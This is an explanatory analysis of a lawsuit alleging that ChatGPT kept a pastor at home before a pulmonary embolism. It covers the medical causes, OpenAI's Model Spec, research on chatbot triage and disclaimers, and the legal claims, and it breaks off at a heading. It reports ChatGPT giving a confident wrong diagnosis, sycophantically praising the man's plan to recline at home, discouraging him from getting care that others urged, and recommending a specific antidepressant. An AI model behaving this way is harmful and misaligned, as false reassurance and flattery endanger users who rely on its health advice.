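Winters said he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks, which implies that a series of missed clots caused his dizziness in June. The spells came on suddenly and kept returning, which would fit clots arriving one after another. Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that an embolism may develop slowly in some patients, with symptoms developing over days.

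This explanation is harder to accept for the first spells, because an embolism causes dizziness by blocking enough of the lungs to reduce the blood supply to the brain, and small clots usually don't block that much. Several small clots together might have done so, or a larger clot might have and then partly dissolved, but either would probably have caused some breathlessness too. The emergency crew on June 8 also thought he was stable.

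Winters's active life before June 4 is a weaker objection. Only about a third of the patients Xiong and colleagues studied had an identifiable trigger for their embolism, so Winters could have developed clots while he was still active.

If Winters did have clots in early June, a D-dimer test or scan might have revealed them in the first week, and anticoagulants would probably have prevented the emergency. But a doctor would first have had to suspect an embolism, and on June 8 the Wells score, which estimates the likelihood of one, would have given little reason to. Winters had been standing in a pulpit, so he would have scored no points for immobility, and his score was zero unless his pulse was above 100 or his leg was swollen.

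One medical visit might not have been enough to diagnose Winters's embolism. In *The relationship between socio-demographic characteristics of patients and diagnostic delay*, a study of 156 patients with an embolism, 60% went to a health institution on the first day of symptoms, but only 20% were diagnosed within 24 hours. Patients who fainted were diagnosed sooner, with a median delay of one day. Winters seems to have nearly fainted in June but stayed conscious.

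### Clots from the recliner

The other explanation is that something else made Winters dizzy, so he stayed in the recliner, and the clots formed while he lay there. This fits his doctors' view of the cause and the fact that the groin tenderness appeared late. It is the better supported of the two explanations, although it doesn't account for the original dizziness.

On this account, a scan on June 8 would have shown clear lungs, and a normal D-dimer result that day would not have indicated whether Winters would have a clot in July. A doctor could still have prevented the embolism by finding the real cause of the dizziness or by getting him to move. If the doctor had sent him home to rest, he might have ended up with the same clots. Tests would have become useful only after a clot had formed, perhaps in late June or not until the tenderness began, when there may have been only hours left to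 act.

Winters stayed in the recliner partly because he was too dizzy to walk around safely. ChatGPT also told him that reclining was the right treatment, which probably made him recline more and gave him less reason to worry about it. It recommended stretches and breathing exercises too, but the lawyers don't say how often he did them or whether they exercised his legs.

The two explanations can both be true. A few small clots may have caused the first dizzy spells, and weeks of lying still then produced more and larger ones. Or the dizziness may have had a harmless cause at first, but the recliner produced clots by mid-June, and small pieces of them reached his lungs and made him dizzier, which kept him in the recliner. In both versions, ChatGPT's advice harmed him both by leaving existing clots untreated and by encouraging new ones. A doctor could have helped at almost any point, by advising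 him to move before clots formed or by prescribing anticoagulants once there were clots to find.

### What the medical records could settle

The report on the July 13 scan would be the best place to look for signs of older clots. Old clots can leave scar-like webs inside the lung arteries and make the arteries shrink, and prolonged high pressure thickens the right ventricle. Creager and colleagues suggest that radiologists report such features. If Winters's scan showed them, some of his clots were probably there well before July. If it didn't, he could still have had small clots in June, because the body dissolves many of them.

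An ultrasound could show whether a clot was causing the tenderness in Winters's groin. A clear result would not rule one out, since ultrasound finds leg clots in only 44% to 71% of patients with a confirmed embolism. Pathologists found no clots in the legs of the man who died after knee surgery, but they found some in the veins around his prostate. The hospital may also have tested Winters for inherited clotting disorders. Such a disorder would explain how clots could have formed before he stopped moving.

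Even complete records might not show which of the two explanations is correct. Kang and colleagues had patients' charts, and in some cases they still couldn't tell whether doctors had missed a clot at the first visit or a new one had formed afterward.

There is less evidence for June, but some should exist. Winters typed blood pressure readings into ChatGPT, and home monitors usually also show the pulse, so the chat log may contain dated measurements of both from the first evening onward. Any clinician who prescribed his medicines that month may have kept notes on his symptoms. The emergency crew probably recorded his pulse and oxygen level on June 8. A low oxygen reading that day would make an early embolism much more likely, but a normal one would not rule it out.

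## What a safe reply would contain, and whether chatbots give it

Doctors regularly meet patients who explain a medical choice by their faith. When a patient or family is hoping for a miracle, some doctors follow a script called the AMEN protocol, which stands for affirm, meet, educate and no matter what. The doctor affirms the hope and shares it with words such as "I join you in hoping", then turns to the facts with "and I want to speak to you about some medical issues", and finally promises to stay with the family whatever happens.

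The script uses "and" because "but" would set medicine against hope. *Honoring Black Hopes*, a critique of the protocol, calls it a giant step forward but warns that the "and" can turn into "a functional 'but'" when doctors only pay lip service to the hope. Its example is a scene from the documentary *Extremis* in which a doctor tells an African American family that the medical team is hoping for a miracle too. The family remains unconvinced, perhaps because the doctor never offers to pray with them.

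AMEN is meant for families hoping against the odds, whereas Winters had an illness that doctors could treat, but it is still useful for examining ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT covered three of the four steps by affirming his faith, joining him in it and promising "I am here with you". The remaining step is to give medical facts, and there ChatGPT gave him a diagnosis that a hospital doctor later rejected.

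Ignoring a patient's faith can also damage trust. In *Religiosity and Engagement in Early Intervention Programme for First‐Episode Psychosis*, 5 of 11 participants described clinicians who gave scientific explanations without engaging with the participants' religious ones. One woman said this made it harder to keep trusting the program. The study was small and concerned a very different illness, but Winters already believed that doctors had dismissed him, and a reply that ignored his faith could have felt like another dismissal.

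### When trust in God delays care

Psychologists call the belief that God controls a person's health "spiritual health locus of control." *Dimensions of Religiousness and Cancer Screening Behaviors Among Church-Going Latinas* measured two forms of it. People with the active form see God as a collaborator in looking after their health. People with the passive form take no protective steps, because they believe God alone is in control.

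Findings on how the belief affects behavior are mixed. *Religious Beliefs, Trust In Public Figures, And Adherence to COVID-19 Health Guidelines* reviews earlier studies, some of which linked the belief to exercise, less smoking and better attitudes toward preventive medicine. One found that people who credited God with control over their health also tended to feel in control of it themselves. *Praying for a Miracle* concludes that religious belief tends to help when it encourages people to care for their own health, and may do harm when they leave that care to God.

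The active form can make medical treatment part of a person's faith. One participant in *African Americans' Culturally Specific Approaches to the Management of Diabetes* said that "God works through doctors", and another said that God had given doctors their knowledge.

But an active believer can still wait too long. In *Religion, culture, and cancer*, a Filipino cancer patient recalls first ignoring the symptoms and praying that they would go away, while they got worse. The paper classes this patient's coping as "active religious surrender" rather than passive deferral, and the patient did later weigh up treatments with doctors. The categories describe a person's attitude to God and don't reliably predict when that person will see a doctor.

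None of this research examines the decision to go to an emergency room. As far as it applies, Winters looks like an active believer, since his faith doesn't seem to have made him wary of medicine. In his lawyers' paraphrase, ChatGPT assured him that God would carry him through no matter what, which is closer to the passive form of belief.

### A reply to the question about his groin

The following reply is an illustration written for this case, not a message from the chat log, and nobody has tested it on patients. It responds to Winters's alleged message hours before the embolism, in which he reported a tender groin and asked whether to go to the hospital.

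> Please go to an emergency department now. New tenderness in your groin after weeks in a recliner could mean a blood clot in a leg vein. Clots can travel to the lungs, and your dizziness makes me more concerned about that. I can't tell from here whether you have one. A doctor can examine you and order an ultrasound. Ask your wife to drive you. If you have chest pain, have trouble breathing or pass out, call 911 instead. Tell the staff about the dizzy spells, the weeks in the recliner and every medicine you take. I told you earlier that resting at home was the right plan. I had no way of knowing that, so please don't rely on it. I know your faith matters to you. Getting examined doesn't mean you trust God any less, and you can pray on the way.

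The instruction comes first because Winters was frightened and had asked a yes-or-no question. The reason comes next because he needed something to weigh against weeks of contrary advice. The sentence about what ChatGPT can't tell serves as a disclaimer, but it is specific to his symptom and directs him to the person who can find out.

The second paragraph makes the trip easier and involves his wife, a nurse, who might have noticed something he left out. It also includes what he should tell a doctor, because his weeks in the recliner would suggest a clot.

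This model answer needs the third paragraph, which most model answers to medical questions would not, because ChatGPT had written the home plan. If it had recommended the hospital without withdrawing that plan, Winters would have had conflicting advice from the same source, and he had already caught it contradicting itself once about medication.

The last paragraph addresses his faith without claiming to say what God wants. Telling him that God wanted him to go to the hospital would probably have been more persuasive, but a chatbot has no authority to say that, and it could just as easily invoke God to keep him at home. If he hadn't mentioned God, ChatGPT could have left this paragraph out. The reply also omits AMEN's promise to stay with the patient, because that would give him a reason to keep typing.

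Doctors could disagree about whether a tender groin alone calls for an emergency department or an urgent appointment. The weeks of immobility and unexplained dizziness make the emergency department the better choice here. Such a reply is also easier to write knowing what happened next. On the evening of June 8, after an emergency crew had found him stable, fair advice would have been to see a doctor within a day or two, or sooner if he fainted or became short of breath.

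Nobody can know whether Winters would have gone, but his repeated questions suggest that ChatGPT's answer mattered to him.

### What OpenAI asked of ChatGPT

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already called for a reply along these lines. The April 11 version (OpenAI, 2025), issued about eight weeks before Winters's first dizzy spell, told models to provide information on medical questions but leave "definitive advice" to licensed professionals. It also told them to add a short disclaimer or recommend qualified help when appropriate.

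In OpenAI's worked example, a user gets dizzy after standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer gives the typical reason, a drop in blood pressure called orthostatic hypotension, lists several possible causes, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is "sudden, frequent, or severe". OpenAI marked a one-sentence answer, "You have orthostatic hypotension", as a violation.

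ChatGPT's answers in June were much closer to the violation. It attributed Winters's dizziness to dysautonomia, then confirmed orthostatic hypertension (a rise in blood pressure on standing, rather than a drop) when he asked. By June 10 his dizziness had been sudden, frequent and severe, and OpenAI's example recommends seeing a doctor for any one of those.

OpenAI's rules also prohibited white lies meant to make a user feel better. They ranked a confident wrong answer as worse than either a hedged wrong answer or no answer. They told models that, in conversations about mental health, they should avoid unrealistic reassurance and not recommend specific medication. ChatGPT's advice on June 22 to choose Lexapro over other antidepressants would have broken the rule on medication if the conversation counted as one about mental health.

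OpenAI was less clear about how firmly a model should speak in an emergency. It did not let users or outside developers switch off its rule on preventing imminent harm, but in the same rule it told models not to be "prescriptive about the solution". In the approved reply to someone who smells gas, the model writes that "you might consider leaving the area immediately". Winters needed a reply more like the approved one in the next example, about a stranger lingering outside the user's home, which lists steps to take at once, beginning with a call to emergency services.

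The OpenAI rule most relevant to faith was a general one, which told models to respect the user's agency and never steer the user toward an agenda of their own. OpenAI counted hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so the rule required ChatGPT to tell Winters about the risk and then leave the choice to him. On that reading, praising his plan as brave without mentioning what could be wrong with him was less respectful than telling him. A model could, however, take the rule as a reason not to press a man who had chosen to stay home.

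The Model Spec describes a goal that OpenAI's models don't always meet. OpenAI has since said that it defines "how we want models to" follow instructions and behave safely. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six companies against published rules of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's own rules and scored lower on regulated advice, the category that includes medicine.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, four weeks after Winters sued. The revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes are relevant to his case, although the unsupported premise in his conversations seems to have come from ChatGPT rather than from him.

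### The missing disclaimers

In October 2024, ChatGPT told Winters to consult a healthcare provider about his numb thigh. Tech Justice Law alleges that by March 2025, any disclaimers directing him to a licensed professional had "disappeared".

The lawyers' account suggests that this is slightly too strong. In June, ChatGPT mentioned a neurologist in passing and wrote that certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider". In their introduction, the lawyers allege only that it failed "in many instances" to direct him to urgent care, so some replies may have done so. Their chart marks disclaimers against his use over time, but they give no totals in the text. The monthly share of medical replies with a disclaimer would be much better evidence.

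Disclaimers have also become rarer across the industry. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and asked a range of models each one three times. (This is not the Sharma group that studied sycophancy in 2023.) The only model from 2022 gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

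The team also asked models to interpret medical images. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 11.7% of its answers about mammograms, the August version to 1.7% and the November version to none.

Sharma and colleagues counted something different from what the lawyers count, so these figures support the lawyers' allegation less than they seem to. The researchers counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They deliberately excluded advice to consult a doctor, which is what the lawyers count. ChatGPT's reply of October 2024, the lawyers' example of how it used to behave, would have been scored as having no disclaimer unless it also contained one of those statements.

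Some of the decline in disclaimers in Winters's log could reflect what he was asking about rather than how long he had been using ChatGPT. Across all the models in the study, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms, 5.2% of answers about test results and 2.5% of answers about medication. Winters's quoted questions followed the same order, from a numb thigh in October to a test result in February and supplement doses in March. The change in topic can't explain the June replies, because by then he was asking about symptoms again.

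A standard disclaimer might not have helped Winters much. ChatGPT already displayed a notice that it could make mistakes, and people soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer. Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers that adapt to how serious the question is. Winters most needed to hear which symptoms meant he should go to the hospital.

### Testing ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and under-triage means rating an emergency as less urgent than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether there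 was an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Testing each of the 60 descriptions in 16 variations produced 960 answers.

Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each description. For half of the descriptions, they agreed on a single right answer. The table shows how often ChatGPT Health gave that answer.

| Correct advice | Answers | ChatGPT Health was right |
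|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

The last row caused the most alarm because it means ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers. But all 64 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 separate answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged. It seems to recognize textbook emergencies but struggle when the danger depends on how an illness will progress.

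ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma case resemble what Winters read about his groin. It identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then discounted it because the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure".

In the other half of the descriptions, including one of a suspected clot in a deep vein, the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels. When those were an appointment within 24 to 48 hours and the emergency department, ChatGPT Health chose the appointment 72.7% of the time. If Winters had received that answer about his groin, the physicians might well have marked it correct, and he would have had the embolism before he saw anyone.

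Comments from friends and relatives also affected ChatGPT Health's answers in these borderline cases. It changed its recommendation in 8 of 240 answers without such a comment and in 32 of 240 with one. Most of the comments described in the paper played the symptoms down, as in "My friend said it's nothing serious", though some were false alarms. Only 21 of the 40 changes were toward less urgent care, and nearly all the changed answers stayed within what the physicians considered safe. In cases with a single right answer, the comments had no significant effect.

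Winters was in the opposite position, since the people around him were worried and ChatGPT was playing down his symptoms. The researchers also started a new conversation for every question to keep earlier exchanges from influencing the answer, so their results can't show what a chatbot does after weeks of defending its own diagnosis.

### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, whereas the researchers required a single verdict based on one message. The researchers did require it to choose one of four letters.

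Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much that requirement mattered. They first wrote an asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got every answer right in both formats.

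The advantage vanished when they reran the original descriptions on six models, which weakens what looked like strong support for OpenAI. The models under-triaged emergencies in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of free replies to the same cases rewritten in a patient's voice. Those under-triaged free replies all told the patient to get care the same day, but the graders had to fit them onto the four-letter scale, where they counted as "within 24–48 hours".

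Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because it wasn't available in their region. Their results still make it hard to treat 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, because that rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

OpenAI's point about follow-up questions remains largely untested, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used single messages. In 60% of the free answers to the emergency cases, the models said the need for more urgent care depended on something the patient should check or report, and a real patient could have replied. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because people leave symptoms out. ChatGPT could have asked Winters questions at any point in several hundred messages, but his lawyers say the long exchange only made its diagnosis firmer.

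### How the complaint describes the test

Winters's lawyers cite the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues as evidence that OpenAI's products routinely miss emergencies. They report its size correctly, and their figure of "over 50% of acute cases" matches the study's 33 of 64, but they leave out that these cases came from two illnesses. They also say the study found that a newer model scored below 70% on "realistic" conversations, but that figure isn't in the paper. It may come from HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of health answers.

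They misdescribe the crisis alerts. They write that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", and explain that the more acute the medical crisis, the less reliably the system advised going to the emergency room. The quoted phrase is close to what the researchers found, but the alerts were banners linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, not advice to go to the emergency room. The researchers tested them only on descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts.

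The banner appeared for 4 of 14 such descriptions, and more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. In one case it appeared in all 16 answers when the description contained only symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT handles a blood clot. The lawyers' explanation also conflicts with the results for strokes and other textbook emergencies, for which ChatGPT Health always sent patients to the emergency department.

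The study is weak evidence about Winters's conversations because it tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched almost six months after his embolism. His lawyers write that ChatGPT Health is built on GPT-4o's architecture, but the version in the study ran on a later model, GPT-5-mini.

### What happens when people use chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o itself and two other models in a randomized experiment. The 1,298 participants, all in the United Kingdom, were given descriptions of medical situations and asked to imagine being at home with the problem. Some had to consult a chatbot. The others could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or what they already knew. Everyone then named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, ranging from staying home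 to calling an ambulance.

When GPT-4o received the full description directly, it named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time. People who used the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming relevant conditions. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

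Part of the trouble was that people left out relevant facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of them. This probably matters less for Winters, who typed his blood pressure readings and sent a photograph from the floor.

Inconsistent advice is a problem that fits Winters's case better. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. When advice varies this much, it is risky to rely on any single answer. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

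In a smaller trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people chose the right level of care 54.8% of the time before consulting ChatGPT and 54.2% afterward. A symptom-checking app called Ada raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT seems to have made people more cautious, since they recognized fewer of the cases that needed only care at home. They also recognized more emergencies, though that increase could be due to chance. ChatGPT therefore doesn't usually keep sick people at home when they ask it a single question, which makes the weeks of accumulated advice look more important in Winters's case.

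### Newer models and religious patients

Recent results are better in some specialties. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognized the cases that needed an emergency department. But half of the cases needed one, so a model that sent every patient there would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies.

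*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) is more worrying for anyone who, like Winters, asks a chatbot whether it is sure. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times, and reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, so a user could learn almost nothing from their stated confidence.

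Chatbots change faster than researchers can publish. The newest OpenAI model that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, but OpenAI was already rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. No model the researchers tested did best in every format, so a good score on one test is a poor guide to how a model will answer a worried person at home.

None of the larger triage experiments examined what happens when a patient talks about God. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied race, sex, obstacles to care and comments from friends, but not religion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reused the same descriptions. Bean and colleagues compared chatbots rather than kinds of patient.

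Researchers could fill this gap with little work, because Ramaswamy and colleagues have released their case descriptions, including one of a suspected clot in a deep vein. One version could add that the patient is praying for the doctors' guidance, and another that the patient is leaving the matter in God's hands. If the second version drew less urgent advice, religious language would be changing the medical advice as well as its tone. A third version could place the question after several weeks of messages about recovering at home. That would come closest to what Winters typed on the last night, and comparing it with the other versions would show whether the religious language or the earlier messages lowered the urgency more.

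## Who answers for the delay: the claims and OpenAI's reply

Winters's lawyers make eight legal claims, and he could win most of them without proving that religious messages kept him at home. Tech Justice Law describes those messages at length in its account of what happened, but the claims don't mention his faith except by incorporating that account by reference. The messages matter as evidence of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, why Winters trusted it and how far it influenced his thinking.

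### A defective product

Under California law, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Winters's lawyers argue that GPT-4o is defective under both tests. They blame its sycophancy, its memory, its human-like manner and its tendency to prolong conversations, and they say it should have ended conversations automatically during a medical crisis.

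The religious replies show several of these features at once. ChatGPT probably drew on a stored profile of Winters's faith, promised to be with him and praised him for following its plan. But a jury could accept this and still doubt that the memory feature caused his injury, because ChatGPT might have given him the same diagnosis and advice to rest without any notes about his faith.

The lawyers point out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics, which they say shows that a safer design was possible. But a request for lyrics is much easier to spot than a dangerous illness in weeks of messages about dizziness. A better example from their own narrative is that in October 2024 ChatGPT told Winters when a numb thigh would need medical attention.

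OpenAI could object that ChatGPT is not a product. Product liability covers goods rather than services or ideas, and the lawyers hedge by calling ChatGPT a "product and/or product-like software". OpenAI could also argue that the First Amendment protects the messages as speech. That argument would be strongest for the religious lines, because American courts avoid deciding whether a religious teaching is sound. The lawyers can rely on the medical statements instead. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's analysis of the case, in May 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected a First Amendment defense of a chatbot's output. That ruling doesn't bind a California state court.

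### Failure to warn

Winters's lawyers say the standard notice about mistakes was not enough, and that OpenAI should have warned him that ChatGPT could give dangerous medical advice and make him dependent on it.

Winters has some evidence that OpenAI knew about the risks of emotional overreliance and medical use. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a public document on the model's abilities and risks, the company called for more research on both. This helps Winters because a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, wrote in another ChatGPT case that liability for failing to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*.

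OpenAI has denied a duty to warn in a case about the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it could not have known what the gunman was planning. That argument fits Winters's case poorly, since he typed his symptoms into the chat and was the person in danger.

Winters must also show that a better warning would have changed what he did. Friends at church had already told him to go to the hospital, and he stayed home. His lawyers can argue that he trusted ChatGPT more than his friends, so a warning about ChatGPT might have persuaded him when their advice didn't. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain, which supports that argument.

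### Practicing medicine without a license

California bars anyone without a physician's certificate from practicing medicine. The lawyers rely on this law under a rule called negligence per se. If a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent, to someone it is meant to protect, the court presumes the defendant was careless. The defendant then has to prove otherwise.

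The quoted messages support this claim better than any other. ChatGPT named Winters's condition, confirmed part of the diagnosis on request, set supplement doses and recommended one antidepressant over others. Matthew Bergman, one of Winters's lawyers, says in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice. But California wrote its licensing law for people, and it isn't settled whether a company breaks that law when its software diagnoses someone.

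ChatGPT's religious statements add little here, because California's medical licensing law exempts treatment by prayer and calling a set of stretches "a form of worship" is not a diagnosis. The statements could still help explain why Winters followed the medical advice.

The lawyers also rely on section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, which prohibits wording in an AI system that implies a licensed human professional is providing the care. They say the law took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after the embolism. California courts normally apply a new law to earlier conduct only if the legislature clearly intended that, so this part of the claim will probably fail.

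This claim would be weak even without the problem of dates, because the lawyers quote no message in which ChatGPT claimed to be a doctor or to hold a license. They argue that its confident tone implied that it was a doctor or held one. Pennsylvania has much better evidence in its suit against Character.AI. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a Character.AI chatbot claimed to have attended medical school and practiced for seven years, and it gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number.

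Winters's claim does not depend on the newer statute, because his lawyers plead it as an alternative to the older one. Even if the newer statute does not apply to his claim, it could still matter to their request about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched the month the statute took effect.

### Privacy of thought

California's constitution protects privacy against companies as well as the government. A plaintiff must show a protected interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI intruded on his mind by making him dependent and impairing his ability to decide about treatment.

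Winters's lawyers quote a 1986 decision in which the California Supreme Court called the mind the "quintessential zone of human privacy". That case was about a city that made employees take lie-detector tests, which are meant to extract thoughts people want to keep private. Winters, by contrast, told ChatGPT his thoughts voluntarily and says it then changed them. Doctors, friends and preachers also change people's minds, and that isn't usually considered an invasion of privacy, so the lawyers need to explain why ChatGPT's influence was different.

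The stored profile best explains ChatGPT's faith-based reassurance. It included a note that Winters drew hope from scripture, and he may not have expected that note to shape an answer about dizziness. In the press release, his lawyers say that OpenAI exploited sensitive information about his beliefs to increase his use of ChatGPT. A privacy claim limited to that allegation would be easier to prove than a claim about control of his mind. OpenAI could reply that he had supplied the information and left the memory feature on.

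The lawyers allege that ChatGPT "completely impaired" Winters's ability to decide whether to seek treatment. That claim goes too far, because he repeatedly questioned ChatGPT's advice and called 911 himself on July 13.

### The other claims and the remedies

Two further claims allege that OpenAI was negligent in designing GPT-4o and in failing to warn about it. They cover much the same conduct as the product claims, but Winters would have to prove carelessness. They would also remain if the court decided that ChatGPT is not a product. Another claim alleges unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices by OpenAI.

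The remaining claim is against Altman personally. The lawyers allege that he took charge of safety work before GPT-4o's release in May 2024 and cut months of testing to days so that OpenAI could launch one day before a competitor. Even if that is true, the link between the rushed launch and the reply about a recliner is weak, because the reply came 13 months later and OpenAI had updated both the model and ChatGPT's memory in between.

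Winters wants compensation and punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. He also asks the court to order OpenAI to:

- end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help
- build in refusals to diagnose or treat that users can't get around
- destroy GPT-4o or stop offering it, and delete training data that came from its users
- warn users about dependency and dangerous medical advice
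- disclose its data sources and keep records of them that others can audit
- pause ChatGPT Health and similar consumer products until independent auditors find them safe

Ending the conversation could be dangerous if ChatGPT didn't first tell the user to call 911. On June 10, Winters was lying on the floor with his phone, and a chat that closed without that instruction would have left him there. A strict ban on diagnosis might also have blocked the October 2024 reply about his numb thigh, because it listed possible causes. None of the orders would directly restrict religious language, but the ban would have removed the diagnosis and treatment plan that language relied on.

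### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's known response to Winters is a press statement from its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, reported in a CBS News extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). Pusateri said that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and that nobody should rely on it in place of professional care, diagnosis or treatment. He said that people have long searched the internet for health information, and that AI can help them find clearer answers and prepare for appointments. He called it misguided to blame chatbots alone when something goes wrong with a person's care, and said doing so "risks getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools".

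OpenAI's terms likewise exclude diagnosis and treatment. But a general rule about using ChatGPT is a much weaker defense when ChatGPT breaks it in conversation, as it did when Winters asked it to confirm a diagnosis and it did so. The lawyers also say OpenAI's usage policies did not explicitly bar people from getting personalized medical advice without a professional until October 29, 2025. If so, OpenAI can't use that rule against what Winters did in June.

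The company also says its newer models are better. When it announced GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it reported a 71% reduction in factual problems in health answers, according to ArentFox Schiff. That is little defense to a claim about GPT-4o in 2025, and it could even help Winters. A California jury can't treat later improvements as proof of negligence, but in a strict product liability claim it may consider them as evidence that a safer design was possible.

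Pusateri's point about blaming chatbots alone deserves more weight, because other people and events clearly influenced Winters.

### Other causes of the delay

California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a term Winters's lawyers use throughout without defining. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

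OpenAI therefore can't win just by naming other causes. Winters must show that he would probably have avoided the embolism, or had a milder one, if ChatGPT had responded differently. That depends partly on whether the clots formed before or during his weeks in the recliner.

Winters's earlier frustration with doctors is a weak excuse for OpenAI, because a company whose chatbot answers health questions for millions of people should expect some of them to be frustrated patients. Doctors had also given him two diagnoses in 2024, so he knew that persisting with doctors could produce answers.

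OpenAI has a better argument about the first few days because the emergency crew found on June 8 that Winters appeared stable. But that argument doesn't apply to June 10, when he was unable to walk, or to the groin tenderness a month later.

Winters has a harder time explaining why he didn't take the advice of people in his family and church, who could see him and urged him to get care. His lawyers say ChatGPT cut him off from these people by exploiting his fear of death and permanent disability and by encouraging him to isolate himself whenever he mentioned someone who wanted him to see a doctor.

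"Cut off" is too strong, since the quoted messages show ChatGPT deepening a separation that had already begun. But ChatGPT's support for a decision Winters had already made could still be a substantial factor if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

The largest gap in the lawyers' account concerns the prescription drugs. ChatGPT offered Winters a plan for "starting Lexapro" and "adding nortriptyline", so he may not have been taking either at the time. If he had prescriptions, whoever wrote them may have known about his dizziness and had a chance to examine him. The lawyers also say his "medical providers" didn't know about the danger of his reliance on ChatGPT, which suggests he had providers. That would fit badly with their claim that he relied exclusively on ChatGPT. Nortriptyline can also cause dizziness on standing, so the dates of any doses matter.

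Winters made choices too, as an educated adult with a nurse at home, and ChatGPT displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. In California, a plaintiff's own fault reduces his damages but does not defeat his claim. Jurors can also assign part of the fault to someone he hasn't sued, such as a careless clinician, and that lowers what a defendant owes for pain and suffering. If jurors set those damages at $1 million and assigned 60% of the fault to OpenAI, 30% to Winters and 10% to a clinician, OpenAI would owe $600,000 for pain and suffering.

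If the quotations are fair, ChatGPT probably had more than a trivial influence on Winters's decision to stay home, because it wrote the plan he was following and kept defending it when he asked about getting help. It will be much harder to prove that he would have avoided the embolism without that advice.

### Mistakes in the complaint

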